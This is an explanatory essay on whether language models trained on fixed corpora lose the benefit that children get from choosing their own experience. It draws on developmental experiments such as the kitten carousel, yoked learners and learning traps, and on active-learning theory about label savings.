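# Does training on fixed data forfeit the advantage of choosing one's own experience?

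## The argument that fixed training data costs a learner something

Children and language models get the data they learn from in different ways. A toddler who drops a cup from a high chair chooses the cup and the moment, looks to see what happened, and often does it again with a spoon. A language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, gets whatever it learns about falling cups from sentences that people wrote for their own purposes and that a company collected before training began. If the collection has no sentence about a cup landing on carpet, nothing the model does during that training can add one.

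The toddler has *self-selected experience*, meaning data that depends on the learner's own choices. The language model starts from a *fixed corpus*, meaning training data that someone assembled beforehand and that the learner cannot influence. Some psychologists and computer scientists think this difference puts the model at a disadvantage that no amount of text can make up for. Other researchers think that enough text can make up for it, or that newer training methods have already closed the gap.

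### How developers make a language model

Developers train a language model in stages, and the first and largest is *pretraining*. They cut a huge collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model, a network with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, predicts each token from the tokens before it. After each batch of predictions, a training procedure changes the weights to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable.

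Companies rarely publish the details of their training runs, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a complete run at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute. The larger model has 32 billion weights, and its main pretraining run covered 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, program code and similar material. Two further stages of 100 billion tokens each added mathematics, code, question-answering and long documents. The team removed duplicates, gave extra weight to better pages and tuned the mixture. A fixed corpus like this is highly selected, but the learner has no part in selecting it.

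A pretrained model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant, so developers then use supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to predict good answers to a set of questions. The Olmo team also used preference tuning, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. In both cases, the data for the stage exist before that stage starts.

In *reinforcement learning* (RL), by contrast, the model writes its own answers to a set of questions, and a checking procedure gives each answer a score, called the *reward*. For a mathematics problem, the reward may record only whether the final result is right. Training then raises the probability of the choices that led to high scores. A *policy* is the rule by which a system picks its next action from what it has seen. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026), the policy is the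 language model, which picks the next token based on the question and the tokens so far. *On-policy data* is data that the learner's current policy produced.

The formulas for fine-tuning and RL are close relatives. Let $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to token $y_t$, after question $x$ and earlier tokens $y_{<t}$. Fine-tuning minimises

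$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\Big],$$

where $D$ is the collection of questions and answers. Pretraining has the same form, with ordinary documents in place of answers. RL moves the weights in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D',\; y\sim \pi_\theta}\Big[A(x,y)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\Big].$$

Both formulas contain the sum over log-probabilities. In fine-tuning the answer $y$ comes from the collection, while in RL it comes from the model (written $y\sim\pi_\theta$). The RL formula also has a new factor $A(x,y)$, the advantage, which is positive for an answer that did better than the model's usual attempts at that question and negative for one that did worse. Fine-tuning therefore makes whatever the collection contains more probable, while RL makes the model's own better-than-usual answers more probable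 and its worse-than-usual answers less probable. Both formulas draw the question $x$ from a set that developers put together, so a language model in ordinary RL influences the answers it learns from but not the questions.

In practice the stages repeat and mix. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model by fine-tuning, then RL, then fine-tuning on the best outputs of the RL-trained model, then RL again. The fixed data in the third step therefore include the model's own earlier outputs.

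Pretraining still uses most of the computing. The Olmo team spent about 47 days on pretraining and its two short extensions, and about nine on everything after, including roughly five on RL. They later continued RL for another 21 days, but on 224 chips, whereas most of pretraining had used 1,024. The longer RL run used about 4,700 chip-days, compared with about 40,700 for the main pretraining run. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from the stages after pretraining and from extra computing at the time of use. An argument against fixed corpora therefore applies to the stage that uses the most computing, but most of the progress may now happen elsewhere.

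### Four premises

The argument that fixed data costs a learner something needs four premises:

1. Choosing their own data helps children learn.
2. Training on a fixed corpus removes that choice.
3. More data of the unchosen kind does not make up for the loss.
4. The later stages of training do not restore the choice.

The argument needs all four premises to show that a language model lacks an advantage every child has. If choosing their own experience doesn't help children learn, a model that can't choose has lost nothing. If a larger volume of data compensates, the model only needs more data to learn as much. If RL already restores the choice, the argument applies only to models that have not yet had RL, which few people use.

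This four-part argument is a reconstruction, and the writers who come closest to it emphasize different parts. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023), the developmental psychologists Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik argue that language models are "cultural technologies", like print or libraries, which pass on what people already know, while children also discover new things by acting on the world. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton argue that human data is nearly exhausted as a source of progress in mathematics, coding and science, and that systems should learn mainly from data they generate by interacting with an environment.

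These two positions differ more than they seem to, because their proponents disagree about imitation. Yiu and colleagues consider imitation half of what makes human culture work, because it lets each person use discoveries that others made, and they consider it useless only if nobody innovates. Sutton gives it almost no role. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave him an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich: nobody in the Arctic can work out from first principles how to find, kill and safely prepare a seal, so the young have to copy their elders. Sutton accepted the example and called such learning "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning". A corpus therefore supplies one of the two things a learner needs on the psychologists' view, but is the wrong place to start on Sutton's.

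*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025) recounts that developmental researchers since Jean Piaget in the 1930s have described children as curious learners who explore systematically. Few dispute that children explore, but testing whether choosing their own experience helps them learn requires a comparison with children who receive the same data without choosing it.

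The best-known comparison of children with language models does not make that separation. Yiu and colleagues used a "blicket detector", a virtual machine that lights up when certain blocks, called blickets, are placed on it. Sometimes one block is enough, and sometimes the machine needs a combination. Four-year-olds who could play freely worked out which blocks mattered. The psychologists then described the children's own trials in words to several language models and asked which blocks were blickets, but the models failed to infer the rule. The models had received exactly the data that the children had chosen, so a lack of well-chosen data cannot explain the failure. Two RL algorithms, which do learn by acting, also did badly. The experiment is good evidence that children and the models of that time drew different conclusions from the same observations, but weak evidence that choosing was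 the reason.

A second test, of tool use, has the same limitation. For example, participants had to draw a circle without a compass and could pick a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. Children aged three to seven picked the useful object 85% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 76% of the time, and an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, 9% of the time. The test did not involve choosing training data. All the models were first pretrained on a fixed corpus, and the gap in scores between the two OpenAI models is about seven times the gap between GPT-4 and the children. Yiu and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-4's lead over the older model came from training on images or from RL on human ratings. These are 2023 systems, so the scores are weak evidence of what current ones can do.

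A model pretrained on a fixed corpus almost by definition doesn't choose its data. It is less clear whether the missing choice can be seen anywhere in the data. In *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024) trained small models on 29 million words of transcribed conversation between children and their caregivers, including what the children said. Children partly shape these conversations, for example by asking about dogs and getting an answer about them. If choosing is valuable because of the words it elicits, the transcripts should be unusually good training data.

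A small GPT-2 model scored 78.3% on a test of grammar after training on transcripts of conversations with children, and 82.9% after training on an equal amount of mixed text. On a test of word meaning, the transcripts did worst of all five sources. Ordering the conversations by the children's age did not help compared with shuffling them. Feng and colleagues conclude that children learn more efficiently than current models, and they suggest that children's interactions with their data may be responsible. That suggestion remains untested, because their own models never interacted with anything. The experiment does cast doubt on the idea that a transcript of a child's chosen experience passes on the benefit of choosing to a learner that did not do the choosing.

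Silver and Sutton argue that more data cannot make up for the loss of chosen experience, because a theorem nobody has proved appears in no collection of human writing. One possible way around this is synthetic data, which is text or simulations that developers generate by computer. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Javed, Sutton's former student and now his business partner, objects that a human expert still has to decide which synthetic data are good. His interviewer offered self-driving cars as a counterexample, since several companies have trained them largely in simulation. Javed answered that engineers had to keep repairing the simulators whenever they failed to match real roads. He thereby concedes that the method works and objects to its dependence on people, which is a weaker objection than his first.

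The argument assumes that later stages of training do not restore the advantage of choosing one's own experience, but its supporters disagree about this, sometimes with themselves. Patel asked why reinforcement learning on top of a language model should not count, given that such models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, closer to computation, and that the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned from the world. Yet Silver and Sutton had cited a mathematical system, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, as a sign that the shift to learning from experience had begun. AlphaProof started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and then generated a hundred million of its own. If that counts as learning from experience, the premise is false for at least one kind of system, and the remaining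 question is how far the exception extends.

### Four things that choosing can mean

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "choosing", which covers at least four abilities. A learner can have some of them without the others.

The mildest way to choose one's own experience is **choosing examples**. A child at the zoo points at an animal and asks what it is called. Her choice decides which name she learns, but it doesn't change the animals.

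**Intervening** means setting the value of something oneself and watching what follows, rather than observing the value it happens to take. Suppose a child notices that the hall light is on whenever a switch is up. Someone else might be working the light from another switch, so the pattern alone doesn't show that her switch controls it. If she flips her switch and the light goes out, she has better evidence that it does.

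A learner can also benefit from encountering its own mistakes. A child pouring milk for the first time may tilt the jug too far and end up with a full cup and milk still coming. Film of adults pouring would show her thousands of good pours and few of these moments, while her own attempts show her the errors she tends to make. RL gives a learner this kind of experience through on-policy data, which the learner generates itself, whereas a corpus of expert work does not.

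Finally, a learner can **continue to choose over time**. A boy who has learned to open the kitchen drawers moves on to the cupboards, and for years what he has learned keeps changing what he looks for next. A language model normally stops learning in this way when its developer releases it. In Sutton's words, "the weights never change", however many people talk to it. The interviewers from Sequoia Capital pointed out that assistants keep notes about their users and adapt within a conversation. Sutton did not accept that as learning, although it does change what the assistant does next.

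Given these distinctions, it is too crude to say that children choose and language models do not. A model trained with reinforcement learning encounters its own mistakes, but on questions that someone else picked. The children with the blicket detector were choosing examples and intervening at the same time, so their success cannot show which of the two mattered. Evidence that one kind of choosing is valuable also doesn't show that the others are. Asking good questions might greatly reduce the data a learner needs in one subject and barely reduce it in another, while the value of intervening depends on whether the learner needs to know about causes.

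### Final ability and the data needed to reach it

The argument is also ambiguous about whether a learner loses final ability or *sample efficiency*, which is how much it achieves from a given amount of data. Let $e(n)$ be a learner's error rate after $n$ examples. Its final ability is the level at which $e(n)$ settles as $n$ grows very large. For a fixed target error $\varepsilon$, the more sample-efficient learner is the one that reaches $e(n)\le\varepsilon$ at a smaller $n$. Two learners can settle at the same level even though one needs a thousand times as many examples to get near it.

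Fixed data can slow a learner down or limit their final ability. Someone who learns Portuguese from years of radio may become fluent, but will take longer than someone who lives in Lisbon and asks questions. A person who wants to know whether a particular sealed box rattles, however, will never find out from books that don't mention the box.

The comparison with children is mostly about efficiency. Children become fluent on far fewer words than language models get, but the models may still become just as fluent in the end. Silver and Sutton's claim that imitating humans cannot lead to superhuman skill in many fields is about final ability. Evidence for one claim is easily mistaken for evidence for the other. If a model reaches expert level after trillions of tokens, its fixed corpus did not cap it below that level, but it may still have learned inefficiently. Choosing one's own experience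 can also speed up learning while lowering final ability. A child who only ever asks about dinosaurs learns quickly about them but may end up knowing less than a classmate who followed the syllabus.

The distinction between losing efficiency and losing ability weakens when data run out. If a learner needs ten times as much text as exists to reach some level of skill, it will never reach that level, even though it could with enough text. Sutton's remark to Sequoia Capital that the internet is finite is relevant here, because when the supply of data is limited, a large enough loss of sample efficiency is also a loss of ability.

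## What children and animals gain from choosing their own experience

To find out whether choosing itself helps a child learn, psychologists can compare her with a *yoked learner*, who receives exactly the data the child chose. If the yoked learner does as well, the benefit came from the data and is available to anyone who can get the same data. If the yoked learner does worse, the child gained something from choosing that the data alone don't provide. The best-known yoked learners are kittens, and machine-learning researchers have since run the same comparison on pairs of programs.

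### The kitten carousel

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein took ten pairs of kittens, raised them largely in the dark, and put each pair in a lighted carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked in a harness while the other rode in a small gondola, which a linkage turned and moved forward whenever the walking kitten did. The walls had the same pattern all the way round, so both kittens saw much the same things changing in much the same way. The riding kitten could move its legs, but doing so did not move the gondola.

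Held and Hein then tested how the kittens used their sight. A normal kitten lowered towards a table stretches out its front paws before it gets there, and it blinks when something approaches its face. On a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a patterned floor just beneath one half and far below the other, it steps down on the shallow side. The walkers did all of this, but the riders didn't stretch out their paws or blink, and on the cliff they showed no sign of telling the shallow side from the deep one. Since the walkers and riders had seen nearly the same things, Held and Hein concluded that an animal has to see the effects of its own movements to learn to guide itself by sight.

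In 1970 Hein and his colleagues tested whether riding had made the kittens timid or got them out of the habit of moving. They had each kitten walk with only one eye open and ride with only the other open. The kitten later passed the cliff test with the eye it had used for walking but failed with the other, whereas a timid kitten should have failed with both.

A kitten might also learn little through whichever eye was open while it was bored. Walk and colleagues tested that possibility in 1988. Some of their kittens watched toy cars race round a track, and others could set a go-cart moving by lifting their heads to close a switch. None could walk about, but those that paid attention to their surroundings learned to tell the deep side from the shallow. Kittens with similar light and nothing to interest them did not. Walk and colleagues concluded that the passively carried kittens in the 1963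 experiment had lacked attention, and that walking itself was not essential. However, their own kittens were not wholly passive, because they moved their heads a great deal while watching, and head movements also give information about depth.

Held's work with adults gives another reason to doubt that the carousel experiment was about choice. He fitted people with prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side and measured whether they learned to compensate. People who walked around did, while people whom an experimenter pushed in a wheelchair did not. In 1964 Held and Mikaelian let people drive the wheelchair themselves, and they still did not adapt, even though they decided where to go. Control over what they saw was therefore not enough. Adaptation seems to have depended on the match between a person's own steps and the changing view. Other laboratories often failed to reproduce the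 difference between active and passive movement, and by the late 1970s the prevailing opinion was that moving oneself helps but is not necessary. Psychologists still disagree, partly because passivity comes in degrees, since a passenger can either watch closely where the wheelchair is going or doze.

The carousel experiment is good evidence that the same visual input can teach two animals very different amounts. It is much weaker evidence that choosing caused the difference, because the carried animal's leg movements also had no effect on what it saw, and it probably had little reason to look.

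### Choosing examples

Experiments in which people learn categories can test the effect of choice separately from that of movement. In 2008 Castro and colleagues showed adults alien eggs that ranged from smooth to spiky. Smooth eggs hatched into birds and spiky ones into snakes, and participants had to find the boundary between the two. Some people chose which eggs to see hatch, while others watched eggs that a computer had picked at random. The people who chose placed the boundary more accurately, but only when an egg's shape predicted the animal fairly reliably.

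Sim, Tanner and colleagues adapted the game for 64 seven-year-olds in *Children Learn Better When They Select Their Own Data*. Each child saw thirteen worms in order of size and had to work out which lived in the green house and which in the blue. In each of up to four rounds, the child learned where two worms lived and then sorted all thirteen. Half the children chose the two worms themselves, and the other half got random ones. In the last round, the children who chose sorted 98.6% of the worms correctly and the others 95.4%.

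That gap is less than half a worm per child. Averaged over all the rounds, the scores were 93.5% and 92.4%, and the difference was not statistically significant. The game was probably too easy to show a larger difference. The results were clearer for the children's choices, which moved towards the boundary, where a new answer was most useful, as the game went on. The choices were still far from perfect. The best method is to keep picking the middle of the worms still in doubt, which finds the boundary after three or four worms, but only 7 of the 32 choosers had sorted every worm correctly after four.

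The comparison group saw random worms, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a yoked child, who watched another child's choices, would have done as well. Gureckis and Markant (2012), in *Self-Directed Learning*, give reasons she might not. Learners in control can concentrate on useful information they don't yet have and uncover information that watching never reveals, and they may remember the material better. A yoked learner sees the same informative examples but may pay less attention to them. She also lacks the knowledge that she made something happen, which matters when the question is about causes. Sim and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment by Sobel and Kushnir in which people worked out a causal structure better from data they had generated themselves than from other people's data.

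One reason choosing helps is that data useful to one person may be useless to another. Suppose Ana suspects that cap colour shows which mushrooms are poisonous, and asks about several that differ only in their caps. Ben is watching, but he is wondering about the gills. Ana's mushrooms all have white gills, so they help her test her idea but tell Ben little about his. *Is it better to select or to receive?* (Markant and Gureckis, 2014) calls this tendency to collect data for one's own current guess a "hypothesis-dependent sampling bias". It uses models of how people test hypotheses to show that the bias can make choosing data better than receiving random data, and better than watching another person's choices.

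They then ran the comparison on people, with one group choosing examples, one receiving them, and a yoked group seeing the choosers' exact sequence. Performance depended on both how people got their examples and the kind of category. According to Sim and colleagues' summary of this work, choosing helps when the category depends on one feature, such as size, but not when it depends on a combination of features. This pattern counts against the idea that choosers simply pay more attention, because an attentive learner should do better at both. It fits the idea that people choose well when their guesses are roughly right. Someone testing one-feature rules when the category depends on two features will collect examples that suit the wrong rules. MacDonald and Frank (2016) repeated the basic experiment and again found that active training improved category learning.

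This benefit depends on people's inability to keep every possible rule in mind. An ideal learner that could do so would learn as much from Ana's mushrooms as from its own, because each example would count for or against all the rules at once. Markant, Settles and Gureckis found in *Self-directed learning favors local, rather than global, uncertainty* that people prefer examples that decide between two possibilities at a time over examples that are uncertain across all the possibilities. It is an open question how far the benefit would extend to a learner that processes many examples together, as a language model does in pretraining.

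### Learning traps

Learners who choose their own experience can avoid the evidence that would correct a false belief, a risk that reading a textbook does not carry. A boy bitten by a dog may keep away from all dogs, and so never meet the friendly ones that would change his mind. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, call this a learning trap, meaning a false belief that persists even after extensive experience.

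Their experiment used pictures of bees that differed in four features, such as having two legs or six, or a spotted or striped body. Approaching a friendly bee won one point, approaching a dangerous one lost three, and avoiding a bee left the score unchanged. A quarter of the bees were dangerous, and these all shared a particular combination of two features, such as six legs and stripes.

A player might notice only that the dangerous bees have six legs. Half of the six-legged bees are harmless, but for every two she approaches, she wins one point and loses three, so it makes sense for someone who looks only at legs to avoid them all. She then never finds out that the spotted six-legged bees are safe, and she earns eight points from every sixteen bees instead of the twelve she would earn by knowing the full rule.

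Li, Gureckis and Hayes (2021), in *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?*, report that fewer than a quarter of the players in one experiment learned the full rule when they were told only about the bees they approached. Most learned it when they were told about every bee, including the ones they avoided. The players whose information did not depend on their choices therefore learned more, which is the opposite of what the argument against fixed data would predict.

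Li and colleagues found the same trap in their own sample of 215 adults, then reversed the payoffs so that players lost one point for approaching three-quarters of the bees and won three for approaching the rest. The odds that a player would learn the full rule instead of a one-feature rule were about eight times higher than with the original payoffs. Li and colleagues think that losses make people more attentive, but a simpler explanation is also possible. When most bees are bad, a player who looks only at legs does best by approaching all the six-legged ones. She loses a point on half of those, so she keeps getting evidence that her rule is incomplete. People can correct a mistaken rule more easily when it leads them towards the things they are wrong about than when it keeps them away.

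Young children are less likely to fall into the trap, apparently because they are more willing to risk a loss to learn something. Liquin and Gopnik (2022), in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task*, built a similar game with wooden blocks that were spotted or striped and black or white. Three of the four kinds were "zaffs", which made a machine show a happy face and earned the player a sticker or a star. The fourth kind lost the player two. In one experiment, with 64 children aged four to seven and 45 adults, children and adults made similar guesses about blocks they had not yet tried. But four- and five-year-olds tried a block they expected to be bad about 76% of the time, compared with about 29% for six- and seven-year-olds and about 6% for adults. The children were also more likely to learn the true rule, though age made no further difference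 once Liquin and Gopnik accounted for how many blocks each person had tried.

In a new experiment, the players could not choose which blocks to test. Some were given all four kinds, which young children tend to test, and others only three, as adults tend to test. Among four- and five-year-olds, 59% of those given all four kinds learned the true rule, compared with 16% of those given three. Among adults, the figures were 43% and 6%. The children given all four kinds did about as well as children of the same age who had explored for themselves in the earlier experiment.

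This is what one would expect if the benefit of exploring came from the data. Liquin and Gopnik composed the sequences themselves instead of copying a particular child's choices, so the test is not a strict yoked comparison. Part of the result is also nearly inevitable, because three kinds of block fit both the true rule and a simpler one, and no learner can tell from them how the fourth kind behaves. Still, the experiment suggests that a teacher can give a child what she would have gained by exploring, if the teacher knows that the fourth kind of block matters and shows it to her. People who assemble a corpus could do the same for a model if they knew which examples mattered and included them.

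The children's curiosity reduced their rewards. In the experiment where they chose for themselves, four- and five-year-olds finished with an average of 8.75 stickers, against 11.16 stars for the adults, even though more of the children than the adults had learned the rule. Their learning was also rather narrow. When Liquin and Gopnik asked about blue blocks with the same patterns after a game with yellow ones, the children were not reliably better than the adults at applying the rule.

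## When choosing examples saves data, in theory

In the worm game, a child who kept asking about the middle worm of those still in doubt could find the boundary after three or four answers. Computer scientists call this strategy *active learning* when a program uses it. They can prove how much data it saves on some problems, and that it saves very little on others.

### What active learning means

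Let $X$ be the set of possible examples, and let $f$ be an unknown rule that gives each example a label, 0 or 1. The learner starts with a set $C$ of candidate rules that includes $f$. A probability distribution $\mu$ describes how often each example turns up. After seeing $n$ labelled examples, the learner settles on a rule $\hat f$, and its error is the chance that $\hat f$ gets the next example wrong:

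$$\mathrm{err}(\hat f)=\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big[\hat f(x)\neq f(x)\big].$$

A passive learner receives random labeled examples from $\mu$. An active learner picks each example after seeing the labels of the earlier ones. The usual comparison is between the smallest $n$ each needs to bring the error down to $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, whichever rule in $C$ is the true one. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) uses the term "label complexity" for the number of labels an active learner requests.

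*Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) describes three forms of active learning. In the first, the learner may ask for the label of any example it can construct, even an unrealistic one such as a horse with wings. In the second, it picks which examples to have labelled from an existing pool. In the third, examples arrive one at a time, and the learner decides whether to ask for each one's label or skip it.

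Constructed questions give the most freedom, but they can make no sense to the person answering. Settles describes a 1992 attempt by Baum and Lang to train a handwriting recogniser this way. Many of the images their program constructed were hybrids of several characters, which people could not label. The method suits experiments better, because an experiment always produces some result. In 2004 King and colleagues had a robot choose and run its own experiments on yeast, and its materials cost about a hundredth of what randomly generated experiments would have cost.

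### Finding a cut-off

Suppose the examples are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true rule labels a number "yes" if it is at or above some cut-off $\theta$. The learner must find $\theta$ to within $\varepsilon = 0.001$.

A passive learner can simply use the smallest number that has come with a "yes". This guess is off by more than $\varepsilon$ only if none of the $n$ examples fell between $\theta$ and $\theta+\varepsilon$. Each example misses that gap with probability $1-\varepsilon$, so all of them miss it with probability

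$$(1-\varepsilon)^n \le e^{-\varepsilon n}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ gives $n=\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$. For 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05 and $n$ is about 3,000. Most of those examples add no information. For instance, once the learner has seen a "no" at 0.4 and a "yes" at 0.6, it can already infer the label at 0.9.

A learner that can construct its own questions first asks about 0.5. If the answer is "yes", the cut-off is at or below 0.5, so it asks about 0.25, and so on. Each answer halves the interval that could contain the cut-off, so after ten answers that interval is 1/1,024 wide.

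The other two forms do nearly as well. With a pool of 3,000 unlabelled numbers, the learner can sort them and find where "no" changes to "yes" in 12 questions. If the same 3,000 numbers arrive one at a time, it needs to ask only about those between the largest "no" and the smallest "yes" so far. For a cut-off near the middle, that takes about 16 questions on average.

| How the examples are chosen | Labels for an error of 0.001 | Labels for an error of 0.000001 |
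|---|---|---|
| At random | 3,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Evenly spaced, fixed in advance | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Accepted or declined as they arrive | 16 | 30 |
| Picked from a pool | 12 | 22 |
| Constructed by the learner | 10 | 20 |
| Picked by a teacher who knows the cut-off | 2 | 2 |

Spacing the examples evenly saves only two-thirds of the labels. The big saving comes from choosing each question based on the previous answers, which is impossible when a fixed corpus is assembled before those answers are known. But a teacher who already knows the cut-off needs only two examples, one just below it and one just above, so a corpus made with that knowledge could require even fewer examples than a learner choosing its own questions.

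The table shows only the number of labels, and the learner with a pool also needed 3,000 examples to choose from. Labels are expensive when an expert has to supply them, and a child can ask only so many questions before an adult loses patience. In pretraining, the next token is the label and comes with the text, so needing fewer labels would help a language model only if text or computing were scarce.

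### Problems where no question helps much

Now suppose the true rule is "yes" on an interval and "no" on both sides of it, as when a radio picks up a single station on a narrow band of the dial. If the station occupies a thousandth of the dial, almost every position is silent, and the listener can't tell from silence at one position whether to turn left or right. Trying a thousand positions in order gives a 95% chance of finding the station within 950 tries. Random tries, which sometimes repeat a position, take about 3,000 for the same chance. Choosing positions therefore takes about a third as many tries, however narrow the band is.

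Dasgupta proves in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* that every method of choosing needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ labels here. Many possible rules each differ from "silent everywhere" in a separate place, so each answer of "silent" can rule out only one of them. Wide bands are much easier. If the station covers a tenth of the dial, the listener finds it in about ten random tries and then locates its two edges by halving, which takes around 30 questions in total.

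Dasgupta measures the difficulty of a problem with a number $\rho$. A good question rules out one or both rules in at least a fraction $\rho$ of the pairs of candidate rules that still differ by more than $\varepsilon$, whichever answer comes back. Any learner needs at least about $1/\rho$ labels to learn some of the rules, unless it has an enormous supply of unlabelled examples. One method succeeds with about $d/\rho$ labels, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of examples that the candidate rules can label in every possible way. The value of $\rho$ is one half for a cut-off and about $\varepsilon$ for very narrow bands.

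Whether a problem is hard can also depend on the form of active learning. Suppose the examples lie on a circle and the true rule is a straight line that cuts off a thin slice of it. A learner that can ask only about points on the circle has the radio problem again, because each point belongs to one slice. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) explains that a learner can avoid this by constructing its own questions. A point far outside the circle is on the slice's side of the line for about half the possible slices, so one answer eliminates about half of them. The radio dial has no such point, so constructing questions does not help there.

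*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) gives an exact test of whether learners that pick from a pool can achieve the large saving. The test uses the star number of a set of rules, which is the largest number of examples for which some central rule has, for each example, a rival that disagrees with it on that example and on none of the others. For a cut-off the star number is two, because only the nearest example on each side can change its label without changing the others. For bands on a dial it is infinite. If the answers are always correct, the number of labels needed grows like $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ when the star number is finite and at least like $1/\varepsilon$ when it is infinite.

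These are worst cases, and in some of them choosing examples still saves labels eventually. *Activized Learning* (Hanneke, 2012) proves that when the answers are correct, any passive method can be turned into an active one that eventually needs fewer labels. In the radio example, the savings come only after the listener finds the narrow station, which takes up to a thousand questions. Locating both its edges to within a millionth of the dial then takes only about 20 more, while a passive listener would need millions of examples. A friend who mentions one position where the station plays saves the listener the whole search, and human text contains many such mentions.

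### When the answers are unreliable

Some errors do little harm. Suppose each answer about the cut-off has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. If the learner asks each question seven times and takes the majority answer, that answer is wrong about 0.3% of the time. Ten halvings then take 70 questions, with a less than 3% chance that any majority is wrong. *Near-Polynomially Competitive Active Logistic Regression* (2025) uses repeated questions in a harder case, where answers become less reliable near the cut-off, and still saves a great many labels.

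The saving shrinks when some answers are nearly random. Suppose a baker wants to predict whether a customer will want a loaf sliced. Four-fifths of customers are regulars, who always want it sliced. The rest are strangers, and either 55% or 45% of them want it sliced, but the baker doesn't know which. If the baker predicts the more common answer for strangers, the prediction is wrong for 9% of all customers. If the baker predicts the less common one, it is wrong for 11%. To get within one percentage point of the best rule, the baker has to find out which answer is more common.

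That takes about 270 answers from strangers for 95% confidence. A baker who asks customers at random needs about 1,350 answers, because only a fifth of the customers are strangers. Choosing whom to ask therefore cuts the number of questions to a fifth, but it doesn't make each stranger's answer more informative. If the true figure were either 52.5% or 47.5%, both numbers would be four times as large. In the cut-off problem, by contrast, halving the permitted error takes only one more question.

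Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, turn a similar construction into a theorem. Let $\nu$ be the error of the best candidate rule. For any set of candidate rules with a finite VC dimension $d$ above one, there are problems on which the number of labels must be at least of order

$$\frac{d\,\nu}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ for a passive learner,}\qquad \frac{d\,\nu^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ for an active one.}$$

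If the best rule is wrong 10% of the time, the active bound is a tenth of the passive one. But both bounds grow with $1/\varepsilon^2$, so the exponential saving is gone once $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $\nu$. The upper bound in *Beyond Disagreement-based Agnostic Active Learning* (2014) has one term in $\nu^2/\varepsilon^2$ and another in $\ln^2(1/\varepsilon)$, both multiplied by a factor that depends on the problem. The second term dominates while $\varepsilon$ is larger than $\nu$, so, roughly speaking, a learner can often reach the noise level with few labels but needs many more to go further.

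For years, the known upper bounds left open whether choosing examples always helps when answers are unreliable. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) proves that it does for every set of candidate rules, because the main term in the number of labels needed is the passive one multiplied by a factor proportional to $\nu$. For a given $\nu$, however, the gain is a constant factor, as it was for the baker.

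The learner can also decline to predict the hard cases. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*, let it answer "don't know" for a penalty slightly below that of a random guess, say 0.49 of a mistake instead of 0.5. The number of labels then again grows only like $\ln^2(1/\varepsilon)$ for problems such as the cut-off. The baker could stop trying to predict strangers and ask them no questions. Without that option, a learner that always asks about whatever it is least sure of can use up its questions on cases whose labels are close to random, which *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) calls "noise-seeking".

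Constructed questions are also less useful when answers are unreliable. The trick with the circle relied on points far from any real example. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) notes that when data follow a bell curve, such points are so rare that every answer about them could be meaningless and the overall rate of wrong answers would hardly change.

### What the theorems assume

The large savings depend on the right rule being among the candidates. Suppose a learner assumes a single cut-off, with "yes" above it, but the truth is "yes" between 0.45 and 0.55 and again above 0.9. It asks about 0.5, gets "yes", and never asks about a larger number again. It ends up with a cut-off near 0.45, which is wrong 35% of the time. A cut-off at 0.9 would be wrong 10% of the time, and a passive learner with enough random examples would find it. More questions of the same kind can't help the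 active learner, because its rule is wrong between 0.55 and 0.9, where it no longer asks. This is the learning trap from the bee experiment, except that here no reward makes the learner avoid anything.

Beygelzimer and colleagues prevent this by giving the learner at least a fixed minimum chance of requesting each example's label. They then count each label more heavily the less likely the learner was to request it. This guarantees that the learner eventually finds the best candidate. In their experiments, the savings were useful but far from exponential. On a test of telling handwritten 3s from 5s, their method requested less than a third of the labels and did about as well as a learner that saw them all. On five standard datasets, another version used between 40% and 82% of the labels, and its error rate ranged from about three percentage points lower to about one higher than with all the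 labels.

The theorems also assume that the learner knows exactly which rules are still consistent with the answers it has received. When the rule is a cut-off, the learner can keep track of this with two numbers. For richer sets of rules the calculation is usually infeasible, and Dasgupta calls his own general algorithm "hopelessly intractable". In 2009 Settles judged that most of the positive theory relied on methods too computationally demanding or too specialised to use.

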